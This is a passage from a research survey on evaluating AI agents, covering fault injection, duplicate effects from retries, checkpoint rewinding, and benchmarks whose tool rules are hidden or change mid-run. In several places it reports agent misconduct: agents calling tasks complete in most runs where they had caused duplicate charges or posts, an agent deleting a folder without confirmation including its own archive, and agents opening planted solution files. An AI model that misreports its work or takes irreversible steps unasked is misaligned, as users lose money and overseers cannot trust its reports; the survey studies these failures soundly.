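Restarting from the beginning removes the mistake and the misleading history, but also all the correct work. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 39% of fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 26% of continued runs, even though the fresh attempts had only the remaining budget. However, this experiment covered only 30 failed runs in which a restart had already looked promising. Always restarting at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points because it also interrupted runs that would have succeeded, so an agent that can restart still has to judge whether to continue its current run.

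Rewinding and restarting also require a way to reset everything the agent has changed, such as checkpoints. In the bank example, restoring the user's computer would bring back an empty memo, but it would not withdraw a post that other people had already read.

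## Tests with injected faults and actions that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. Retrying may charge the customer twice, and giving up may leave the renewal unpaid. A grader that checks only whether the subscription is active would pass a run with a double charge.

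The lost confirmation is an external fault, because the agent's request was correct. Researchers study such faults by injecting them, using test software that interrupts a chosen call and returns an error to the agent.

Software engineers have several defences. An *idempotency key* is a label the sender attaches to a request. If a second request has the same label, the service returns the first result instead of charging the card again. *Compensation* is a later action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. A *checkpoint* is a saved state that the software can restore, which recovers files but not money. An agent can also look up the customer's recent charges before retrying.

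### Recovery on tasks the agent can already do

An agent that fails after a fault might have failed without one. To separate the two cases, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran every trial twice from the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. For pair i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run succeeds and Fᵢ be 1 if the run with the fault succeeds. Then:

conditional recovery rate = (C₁F₁ + C₂F₂ + … + C_N F_N) / (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N)

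The rate covers only pairs in which the agent could do the task. This avoids the weakness in Letta's comparison, where the recovery tasks were probably harder than the clean ones.

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 workflows such as renewing a subscription or paging an engineer. The fault was always a lost confirmation. A run succeeded only if it produced every required effect exactly once. Of 2,880 normal runs, 2,406 succeeded (83.54%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, the paired run with the fault also succeeded, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72%.

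These figures are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the harness controlled the response to the error. Sah and colleagues compared three policies. Naive retry resends the call up to three times, and produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials. The second policy adds idempotency keys. The third keeps a local journal of calls but cannot check the remote service, so it usually retries too. The conditional recovery rates were 42.8% for naive retry, 53.5% for idempotency keys and 43.9% for the journal.

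The advantage of keys over naive retry is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 24 percentage points, and it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Keys work only if the service recognises them, and only three of the twelve services did. On subscription renewals, keys raised recovery from 40% to 100%. In five other workflows, nothing stopped a repeated call from taking effect, and recovery was 0% with or without keys. Some workflows were safe even with naive retry. Git, for example, does not allow a second release tag with the same name.

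Most workflows had results at or near 0% or 100%, so the average depends heavily on which services the designers chose. More runs of the same 12 workflows would not change that. The workflows are also short, averaging 1.5 tool calls in a normal run, so the test isolates one decision and does not measure how well a long task is managed.

Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79% of the normal runs. With naive retry, their conditional recovery rates were 21.1% and 21.9%, about half the rate of the small Llama models, which suggests that the measure doesn't reflect a model's skill at recovery. Keys raised the combined rate from 21.5% to 33.2%, but the increase again narrowly missed statistical significance.

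When the researchers made all twelve services recognise keys, the rate rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 occurred before the model had called any tool.

### Faults before, during and after a change

Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred, using the two commercial models and the four workflows in which a change can stop halfway. They added a fourth policy, which checks whether the change has taken effect before retrying. The table gives conditional recovery rates.

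| Policy | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Before the change, a retry is harmless, so the policies do about equally well. After the change, a retry can create a duplicate, so checking first helps a great deal.

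A fault during the change leaves the system half altered, and neither repeating the call nor doing nothing completes the work. The checking policy recovered every time in the workflow that puts a new version of a service online and then directs users to it. It found the new version already running and went on to the second step. It never succeeded in the other three workflows. In one, an interrupted Git command left a lock file that blocked all further attempts, and the policy had no way to remove it. In the storage workflow, the check could not detect a partly finished upload, so the policy started another one.

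Across all 12 workflows with a lost confirmation, the checking policy succeeded in every pair where the normal run had succeeded. But in seven of those workflows it had no way to check whether the change had gone through, so it didn't retry. This counted as success because the change had always gone through in the test. If the card had never been charged, not retrying would have left the renewal unpaid.

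### When the model decides whether to retry

LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, closes this loophole by returning the same timeout whether or not the change took place. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) used it to test nine models on tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases. In the basic set-up, the model chose how to respond to an error and was instructed to make each action happen exactly once. LIMBO records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

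The table shows how often the six strongest models produced a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

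When a confirmation was lost, these models nearly always checked whether the first request had worked. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, produced duplicates in 18% of such cases. When the request had really failed, agents still completed the task 99% of the time.

Both studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under UndoBench's naive retry, 65.6% of its trials contained duplicates. In LIMBO, where the model decided for itself whether to retry, 14% did, counting lost confirmations, misleading errors and half-finished batches together. The tasks differ, but the retry policy probably accounts for much of the gap. When Li gave four models a harness that retried automatically, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness had often created a duplicate before the model saw any error.

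Telling the models to perform each action exactly once also helped. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup can resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

Checking whether an action went through does not prevent a duplicate when the first request is still being processed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the post and published it again. The first post then appeared, and the agent reported that the task was complete.

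More careful checking cannot solve this problem in general. An agent that always finishes the task within time T when a request is lost for good must resend the request before T. Suppose the request is instead delayed by more than T + λ, where λ is the time a new record takes to show up in a lookup. Until the request arrives, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost, so it sends a second one, and both take effect.

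Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved 99% exactly-once success. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour achieved 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every action accepted an idempotency key and the harness attached one, exactly-once success was 94%, and the average run took a minute and a half.

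When the services offered keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault. This cut the rate of duplicates after delayed requests from 61% to 9% in the four models tested. No retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

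The other safe response is to ask a person. LIMBO includes a human operator who can find out what happened to a request. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models usually asked the operator and produced duplicates in only 13% of runs, compared with 28% when a reliable lookup existed. A lookup that cannot show requests in progress can therefore do harm, because agents trust it.

One safeguard, a message telling GPT-6 Sol that the harness would check before any retry, had a similar effect. The model then asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

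### Faults that a retry can safely fix

Timeouts are much easier to handle if the request never ran. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects timeouts, rate limits (refusals because the agent has made too many requests), incomplete responses and altered data formats into tasks such as booking flights. When a call times out or hits a rate limit, the test software returns the error without running the tool, so the agent can safely repeat the call. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent keeps trying, but not whether it avoids making a duplicate payment.

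In the comparison of fault types, agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most damaging, and some agents did abandon the task when they hit one. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the highest and lowest differ by only four runs.

A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. One that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Reflection may interfere with simply retrying, though the samples are too small to be sure. Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, and Khanal and colleagues point out that the tasks are short.

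### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Checkpoints can undo damage that an agent has done to its own workspace. In the ReTrace experiments, agents gained little from returning to an earlier state when they had to restore it themselves. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores it for them. The system saves the agent's files and context (the instructions, actions and results that the model has in view) at every call to the model. If the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

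Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three other suites. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it learns the first requirement it has not met and can continue. The run ends in failure if the agent misses the same requirement in five consecutive submissions.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4. The last three rows each remove one part of the system.

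| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, files not restored | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind, context not restored | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind, no note | 51.2% |

Two of the reduced versions did worse than an agent that never rewinds. If the agent rewinds only its context, it loses its record of the abandoned work, but the altered files stay on disk. Without a note, it may repeat the same mistake.

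One task shows why rewinding partway can work better than continuing or restarting. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then build a catalogue, without changing six deliberately damaged test files. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its library repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

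Zhuang and colleagues also had the agent continue 50 failed runs from their final states, with and without the ability to rewind. It completed 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without. The agent did not have to notice the failure, because it had already received check results showing which requirement it had missed.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more tasks out of 89. Rewinding helped most on tasks that took long runs without it, so it may help less on shorter tasks.

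Some actions cannot be undone even inside a container. In another MettleBench task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only as commits that no branch points to, and a thorough purge of the passwords deletes such commits. An agent that purges before recovering the work loses it permanently, unless it has a copy or can return to an earlier state.

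AgentRewind restores only the workspace, so it cannot undo a network request, a call to an outside service or a change in a program running elsewhere. It avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint by reading their results from a log. But if an agent pays an invoice, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the payment, nothing in its context shows that it has already paid unless its note mentions the payment.

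Wang and colleagues cite work in which restored agents could repeat payments in this way. They add that idempotency keys may not prevent this, because the model writes the request again each time and the new version may not match the old key. UndoBench, for example, calculates its keys from the exact contents of the call, so a reworded message would get a different key. This method would also treat two intended payments of the same amount to the same person as one.

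### Effects that a reset and a final check leave out

SWE-bench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench reset or discard the environment after each run, so an agent's mistakes rarely have consequences outside it. A coding agent can safely run the same test twice, but a repeated charge or email affects somebody. Scores on these suites are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent checks before it repeats an action.

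A grader that inspects only the final state can miss duplicated effects. In LIMBO's runs with faults, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the required results 100% of the time by a measure that allows extra copies, but only 77% of the runs produced every effect exactly once. A refund can hide a duplicate charge from a final-state check because it makes the customer's balance correct again. The agent's own report can't replace a ledger, since agents described the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

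Final-state grading also gives an agent no credit for pausing before an irreversible step. LIMBO found no sign that agents take more care when the stakes are higher. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task that tells the agent to archive one file and then delete everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking for confirmation, including the archive it had just made.

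Existing collections of failed runs do not show how agents deal with effects that cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues could not study this because none of the 95 failed runs they analysed had changed a shared or outside system.

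## The criticism that fixed rules spare agents from revising their beliefs

In August 2026, Toh and colleagues argued that SWE-bench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench keep the rules of an environment fixed, and so fail to test whether an agent can revise what it has learned about that environment. The tests with injected faults also keep the rules fixed. They interrupt an agent's calls, but after a lost confirmation, the payment service still charges cards as it did before.

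They grant that these suites test multi-step reasoning rigorously, even in noisy settings. But they object that the suites usually provide feedback rich in meaning and keep the mechanics stable, "rarely requiring the agent to question its fundamental understanding of the environment". They add that tools with standard names test what a model has memorised more than its ability to work out how a tool behaves.

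The criticism combines two independent claims. The first is that the rules never change during a run, so a correct belief stays correct. The second is that familiar names make the agent's first beliefs correct, so it has little to revise.

The point about feedback is weaker, because rich feedback makes an agent's wrong beliefs easier to correct but no less likely to occur. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, also describes feedback there as rich. The agent can inspect the output as evidence and rerun commands and tests to check its work.

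### Familiar and unfamiliar tools under fixed and changing rules

Separating the two claims gives four combinations:

| | Rules stay fixed | Rules change |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | An agent searches Django's code with grep, which works as the model learned in training | An update stops a web server from rereading its settings file on restart |
| Unfamiliar tools | An agent works out what the command fn_d588 does, and the answer stays true | A command that read files in one task does something else in the next |

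Most tasks in the three suites combine familiar tools with fixed rules. Terminal-Bench has some unfamiliar tools, such as the encryption program written for the benchmark, but that program comes with help text and never changes. The original OSWorld came closest to combining familiar tools with changing rules, because some of its tasks used live websites. However, those sites changed between runs, and nobody planned the changes as a test.

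Toh and colleagues' ScrambleToolBench covers both combinations with unfamiliar tools. Hiding a tool's name mainly tests learning, because an agent that has never seen fn_d588 has at most a guess about it, which it can drop after one error. Changing a tool's behaviour tests revision. When a restart command stops working as it did, the agent has to give up a belief that both its training and its own earlier success support. Most of the fall in ScrambleToolBench's average completion rate already appears when the names are hidden and the rules stay fixed.

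Familiar names can also mislead. Toh and colleagues call their meaningless names a worst case and note that names in real systems are often misleading, incomplete or out of date. An agent may at first wrongly believe that a familiar server rereads its settings on restart, even though the server has never done so.

METR found an example when it tried to make a task harder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original task, in which the agent has to look up a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of nested folders. METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and told the agent only that the answer was in one of the files. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

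In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. When METR removed that phrase from the instruction and also changed the file names, o1 searched more widely. Because METR made both changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. It still shows that a familiar-looking name can lead an agent to a false belief, and that an agent may guess instead of revising that belief.

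### Debugging as belief revision

Debugging requires an agent to revise its beliefs, as when it suspects one function and then finds the bug in another. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common single cause of decisive errors on Terminal-Bench was unchecked assumptions, which are beliefs the agent needed to question and didn't. This counts against the idea that the suites seldom require belief revision.

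Toh and colleagues could answer that such beliefs are not fundamental. The agent that misread "sudo: not found" was wrong about which programs were on one machine, not about how Linux handles commands. But the boundary isn't sharp. An agent that calls a function missing from an old version of Django is wrong about how its environment works.

An agent has many chances to be surprised by unfamiliar code. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that an agent starts each task without knowing the codebase and has to explore it. But they also argue that success rates cannot show whether an agent adapts to what it sees or follows patterns learned in training.

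To separate the two, they planted complete solutions in the environment. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they put a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a suite of everyday tasks such as managing email, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution. The table gives the range across three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
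|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
| AppWorld | more than 90% | at most 6.3% |

Putting a file with the solution in gpt-oss-120b's folder raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified only from 45.9% to 46.9%. The model solved nearly half of the tasks while mostly ignoring that file.

Familiar tools seem to be part of the reason. Agents with a special tool for editing files were less likely to use a solution they had seen than agents with only a plain command line, even though the tool raised their success rates on the ordinary benchmark. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a dedicated tool fall back on a learned routine instead of examining their surroundings. If so, the routine can raise scores on SWE-bench, as the claim about familiar names would predict. But telling agents to explore before acting also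 raised scores on the three unmodified benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about belief revision. A planted solution doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, so ignoring it doesn't leave the agent with a false belief. Some agents may also have left the file alone because using it looked like cheating. The models were also much weaker than the strongest of 2026. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often, in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs at high reasoning effort compared with 11% at low effort.

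### The comparison table

Toh and colleagues support their criticism with a table that compares ten benchmarks on six features. SWE-bench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 have identical entries.

| Feature | The three suites | ScrambleToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to discover tools | No | Yes |
| Tools have obscured meanings | No | Yes |
| The session is continuous and interactive | Yes | Yes |
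| Tasks form a progressive sequence | No | Yes |
| Actions fail at random | No | Yes |
| Tools change | No | Yes |

The entries for obscured meanings and changing tools are fair, because none of the three suites hides what its tools do or changes how they work during a run.

The entry for tool discovery depends on the definition. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a suite that also appears in the table, counts a task as tool discovery if the agent has to find the tools or resources it needs during the run. Some Terminal-Bench tasks meet that definition at least partly, because the agent has to notice that a library is missing and install it, and may also have to learn an unfamiliar program from its help text. Toh and colleagues give AgentGym2 at least partial credit for tool discovery but give Terminal-Bench none.

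The "no" entry for random failures is a reasonable summary of what the suites were designed to test, though agents in OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 did run into outside faults. The designers treated these faults as defects and repaired them.

The "yes" for SWE-bench under continuous interactive session is too generous, because in the original 2023 set-up a model read the issue and replied with a single patch. The interaction comes from the harness people now use to run the benchmark.

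A larger problem is that all six columns are features of ScrambleToolBench, so it is the only benchmark with a full row. Xi and colleagues have a similar table with different columns, including realistic environments, complete data analysis and inserted distractions, and AgentGym2 is the only benchmark there with a "yes" in every column.

ScrambleToolBench would fail the first of AgentGym2's tests because it runs in a simulator written in Python. Its ordinary commands only look up information, so an agent that calls the wrong one wastes an action but can't overwrite a file or stop a program. For studying recovery, a column for whether mistakes damage the environment matters as much as one for whether tools change. The three suites would get a "yes" in that column and ScrambleToolBench a "no".

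The table also lists the 2024 version of OSWorld, although OSWorld 2.0 had come out about six weeks before Toh and colleagues' paper. Adding OSWorld 2.0 would not have changed the last column, but it would have shown that a benchmark can change during a run while its tools stay the same. The table has no column for that distinction.

### Changing facts without changing rules

During some *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, messages arrive that change the facts but not the rules. The designers added them to test whether agents revise earlier decisions or treat the first state they saw as final. In the purchase order task, agents often built an early decision into their plans and did not fully correct it after later messages.

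Changing a fact can be enough to make a strong model fail. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated clinic. The agent sees an appointment's location, which then changes in the clinic's records when the agent starts to fill in the booking form. No message announces the change, but the page with the current location remains available.

The result depended on what the agent saw just before confirming the booking. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when it saw nothing extra and in 2 of 16 when it got a reminder to check and a link to the record. When the form displayed the new location, it succeeded in 15 of 16. So the agent could act on the new location when shown it, but it rarely rechecked a fact it had already seen, even after a reminder.

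In a second task, the agent approves insurance claims while the company's payment limit changes. The correct amount is:

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims $900 and must pay the first $100 (the deductible). Under a limit of $1,000 the agent should approve $800, but if the limit drops to $600 it should approve only $600. Claude Opus 5 rechecked the limit without prompting and was right in all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten, but in nine of ten when the form showed the current policy. With so few tasks, Sonnet's improvement is not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper.

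The same model therefore never caught the change in one setting and always caught it in the other. Kadu and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, because the tasks and set-ups differ. But the clinic result counts against the assumption that a strong agent will revise a belief whenever the evidence is one click away, and a suite that never changes facts would not reveal this problem.

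*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a criticism closer to the one about fixed rules. It lists SWE-bench and OSWorld among benchmarks with static environments, where tools and data structures are fixed. Real services add, reorganise and withdraw functions. For example, an online shop might introduce payment by instalments, or replace several lookups with one command that returns a customer's purchase history.

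They distinguish this evolution from variety. A benchmark could test an agent in fifty unrelated shops and still not show how it copes when one shop changes. In an evolving environment, each version keeps everything from the previous one that the update didn't touch, and carries each change through all the parts that depend on it. Much of what an agent learned from the old version is therefore still correct, but some is not, and the agent has to tell which.

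Their system, ProEvolve, generated 200 versions of an online shop and 20 of an airline booking service. The tools keep meaningful names, so ProEvolve covers familiar tools whose rules change, a combination missing from both the three suites and ScrambleToolBench. But the changes come between versions, so an agent that starts a task with no memory of an earlier version has no old belief to revise.

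### METR's list of what makes work messy

In a 2025 paper, METR made a similar criticism of its own tasks, listing five ways they differ from real work. Software can grade all the tasks, none involve other agents, few limit resources much, and few penalize a single mistake. Their environments also typically don't change much unless the agent acts on them.

To estimate how much such differences matter, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors and gave each task one point per factor. Several of the factors bear on belief revision:

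- **Dynamic environment.** The environment changes in ways that matter to the task even if the agent does nothing.
- **Difficult counterfactuals.** The agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect. In METR's example, an agent is speeding up a system that sometimes slows down by itself, which the instructions don't mention.
- **Information seeking.** The agent has to find out something it could not have known in advance, such as how a new system behaves.
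- **Novel situation.** An unusual constraint or property makes the task much less routine.

The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each additional point, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted.

This supports the general complaint that benchmark tasks are easier than real work of the same length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing environments. The score adds up all 16 factors, including some that have little to do with belief revision, such as competition with other programs. The "dynamic environment" factor itself covers changes in facts as well as rules. METR acknowledges that it chose the factors partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, which may have exaggerated the effect.

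Agents improved at about the same pace on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. Static benchmarks may therefore overstate what agents can do at a given moment but still show accurately how fast they improve. However, the comparison covers only the range of messiness in METR's tasks, and its data end well before the release of current models.

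### Why designers keep the rules fixed

The best defence of fixed rules is that they make scores comparable. The first version of OSWorld used live websites, and XLANG Lab concluded that uncontrolled changes to those sites could gradually weaken the benchmark's signal. Research groups also ended up with their own versions of the environment, and some altered tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab advised future designers to build more controlled environments for tasks exposed to outside changes.

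The same announcement lists adaptation to changing interfaces as a skill agents still had to master, so the repairs removed some of the changes that might have tested it. This was a small loss, because uncontrolled changes give an agent run in March different tasks from one run in June, which makes them a poor test.

OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites for the same reason, but notes a drawback: agents may learn over time to exploit quirks of these fixed sites. Takeover tests also depend on stable mechanics, because they replay recorded actions.

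A reproducible benchmark can include planned changes, though not accidental ones. In the clinic test, the location changes when the agent makes its first booking request after receiving the page with the old location. The change therefore comes at the same point in the task whether an agent takes 20 steps or 60 to reach the form. ProEvolve records exactly what each update adds, reorganises or removes. A designer could script a rule change in the same way, and every agent would face it.

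Planned changes make grading harder. An agent may book the wrong location through no fault of its own, either because the change happened before it saw the old value or because it never received the display with the new one. Kadu and colleagues therefore check, before any agent runs, that each task's change happens once and affects nothing else, that the agent receives the right information, that a scripted solution still works, and that the grader accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones.

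They then tested their grading on records that they or others had deliberately corrupted. In one set, it accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. In a set that outsiders had generated, it caught 25 of 39, while simple checks of the logs caught 4. So a benchmark with planned changes can be reproducible, but it takes more work to build and its scores can be wrong in more ways.

### Which part of the criticism holds

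The criticism is correct that SWE-bench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench have fixed rules. OSWorld 2.0 does too, since its messages change facts and requirements but not the rules. The claim that familiar names spare agents from revising their beliefs is much weaker, because names can mislead, codebases contain surprises, and agents on Terminal-Bench often fail because they hold on to a false assumption.

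The three suites don't test a narrower kind of revision, in which an agent has to stop trusting something it correctly learned about its tools. An agent, or a method for giving agents a memory, can score well on them without checking whether its knowledge is out of date.

ProEvolve's experiments suggest that this can matter in practice. Memory methods developed for static environments often reduced tool calls in later versions of a service, but agents completed less of their tasks because some of what they remembered no longer applied. An agent that works for an hour in a sealed container will seldom have this problem, but an agent that uses the same online services for months and keeps notes on how they work probably will.

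## Tests whose rules are hidden or change during a run

To test whether an agent can drop a belief that used to be correct, a benchmark has to let the agent learn a rule and then change the rule. Toh and colleagues criticise the mainstream suites for keeping their rules fixed. They built ScrambleToolBench to test whether agents can drop such beliefs, though it also hides the names of its tools.

### How ScrambleToolBench works

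The agent works on a simulated computer with 28 tools that do things like list folders, read files and look up network addresses. Each tool has a random name, such as fn_d588, and its parameters have names such as arg_0. The words that report success and failure are also random. If the agent uses the wrong parameters, an error message lists the ones the tool expects, but the agent has to work out what the tool does from its output.

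An episode consists of five tasks in one continuous session. In one task, the agent looks through the computer's scheduled jobs to find a backup script and its log file. Each task requires four tools and has a limit of 100 actions. Tasks share some tools, so an agent that remembers what it has learned should need fewer actions later in the episode.

Toh and colleagues then add three difficulties. Remapping reassigns the names of 7 of the 28 tools between tasks, so the name that used to read files might now list running programs. Timeouts make 15% of valid calls fail with a timeout message, though these failures don't count against the agent's budget. Time windows give the agent ten actions to finish certain tasks after it issues a trigger command. If the agent takes longer, the task resets and its intermediate results become useless.

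The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed all five tasks. Each figure for a single model comes from 20 episodes, so 90% means the model failed two episodes.

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, fixed rules | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden names, fixed rules | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
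| Hidden names and remapping | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Hidden names and timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Hidden names and time windows | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Hidden names and all three difficulties | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points in the fall from 93% to 3% that Toh and colleagues emphasise. Remapping by itself lowers the average by only another 9 points. That average understates the effect of remapping on weak models, because six of the 15 models already complete no episodes with hidden names, so their scores can't fall further.

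The strongest models handle each difficulty fairly well on its own, but not all three together. Remapping and time windows probably make each other harder to handle. Claude Sonnet 5 needed an average of 26 actions per episode with ordinary names, 116 with hidden names, and 194 with both hidden names and remapping. It has enough actions for a long search when each task allows 100, but not when only ten are left.

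The requirement to complete all five tasks also makes the combined result look worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks in that condition but completed only a quarter of the episodes.

Toh and colleagues never remapped tools with ordinary names, so their results do not show how agents would cope if familiar tools changed. Such a change might be easier to notice, because an agent that calls read_file and gets a list of running programs can see immediately that something is wrong. But the agent might also find the change harder to accept, because it would have more reason to believe that the tool still works as it used to. The fall to 3% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a suite such as Terminal-Bench changed its rules during a run.

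### A cheap way to find a tool that has moved

An agent can find a remapped tool without trying all 28 names by using a method Toh and colleagues call *cycle tracing*. This works because the field names in a tool's output stay the same when the tool's name changes, so the agent can recognise a tool it has used before.

Suppose the names A to G shift by one, so that the tool once called A is now B, the old B is now C, and so on, up to the old G, which is now A. The agent needs to read a file and remembers the file reader as A.

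1. It calls A and recognises the output of the tool that used to be G.
2. Since that tool has left G, the name G must now belong to another tool. The agent calls G and finds the old F.
3. It continues through F, E, D and C, each time calling the old name of the tool it has just found.
4. It calls B and finds the file reader.

This takes seven calls. The last one reads the file, which the agent had to do anyway, so the search adds six calls. The agent doesn't need to know how many names have changed or that they form a cycle. By the end it has learned all seven new names, so it needs no extra calls to find a second remapped tool.

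Often the agent needs at least one of the remapped tools. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that all four tools for a task come from the 21 unchanged ones is C(21, 4) / C(28, 4), or about 29%. The expected extra cost is therefore:

(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 0.708 × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls

By comparison, searching the names at random would cost an average of 14 extra calls for a single remapped tool.

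The table gives the average number of actions per task after the first, with both models at high reasoning effort. A task needs five actions, of which four are tool calls and one submits the answer.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions without remapping | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| Actions with remapping | 28.7 | 36.9 |
| Actions beyond the necessary five, with remapping | 23.7 | 31.9 |
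| Multiple of the expected cost of cycle tracing | 5.6 | 7.5 |

These multiples overstate the effect of remapping, because both models also use more than five actions when nothing changes. Remapping itself added 18.8 and 20.6 actions, which is 4.4 and 4.8 times as many as cycle tracing requires.

Agents also could not always trace the cycle. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the 28 tools and Claude about 22, and neither model ever got a response from all 28 in these runs. If an agent reaches a tool it has never used, it can't look up the old name and can't continue the trace. An agent that has successfully used 21 tools, including the one it needs, has only about a 13% chance of having used the other six in the cycle.

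Toh and colleagues calculate that an agent could identify every tool in 47 calls. Gemini used 40 actions on the first task and Claude used 46, but neither used them to try every tool.

Single steps in the chain provide better evidence. Each time an agent discovered that a name had changed, Toh and colleagues checked whether it tried the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini did so in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% for random choices. Claude did so in 14.1%, compared with 10.6% for random choices, a statistically significant but small difference.

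An agent can revise its beliefs without finding this shortcut. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with remapping, so it must have eventually given up its outdated beliefs. Cycle tracing also relies on existing commands exchanging names. Software updates seldom do this, though they often rename or remove commands.

### Outdated beliefs and the effect of extra help

Some agents keep using a tool name after its function has changed. In one episode, Qwen 3.6 27B learned that fn_fc40 searches for files. After a remapping, fn_fc40 returned empty results. The model treated its search patterns as the problem and kept calling fn_fc40 with different ones. The error was latent because a working search tool also returns empty results when no file matches.

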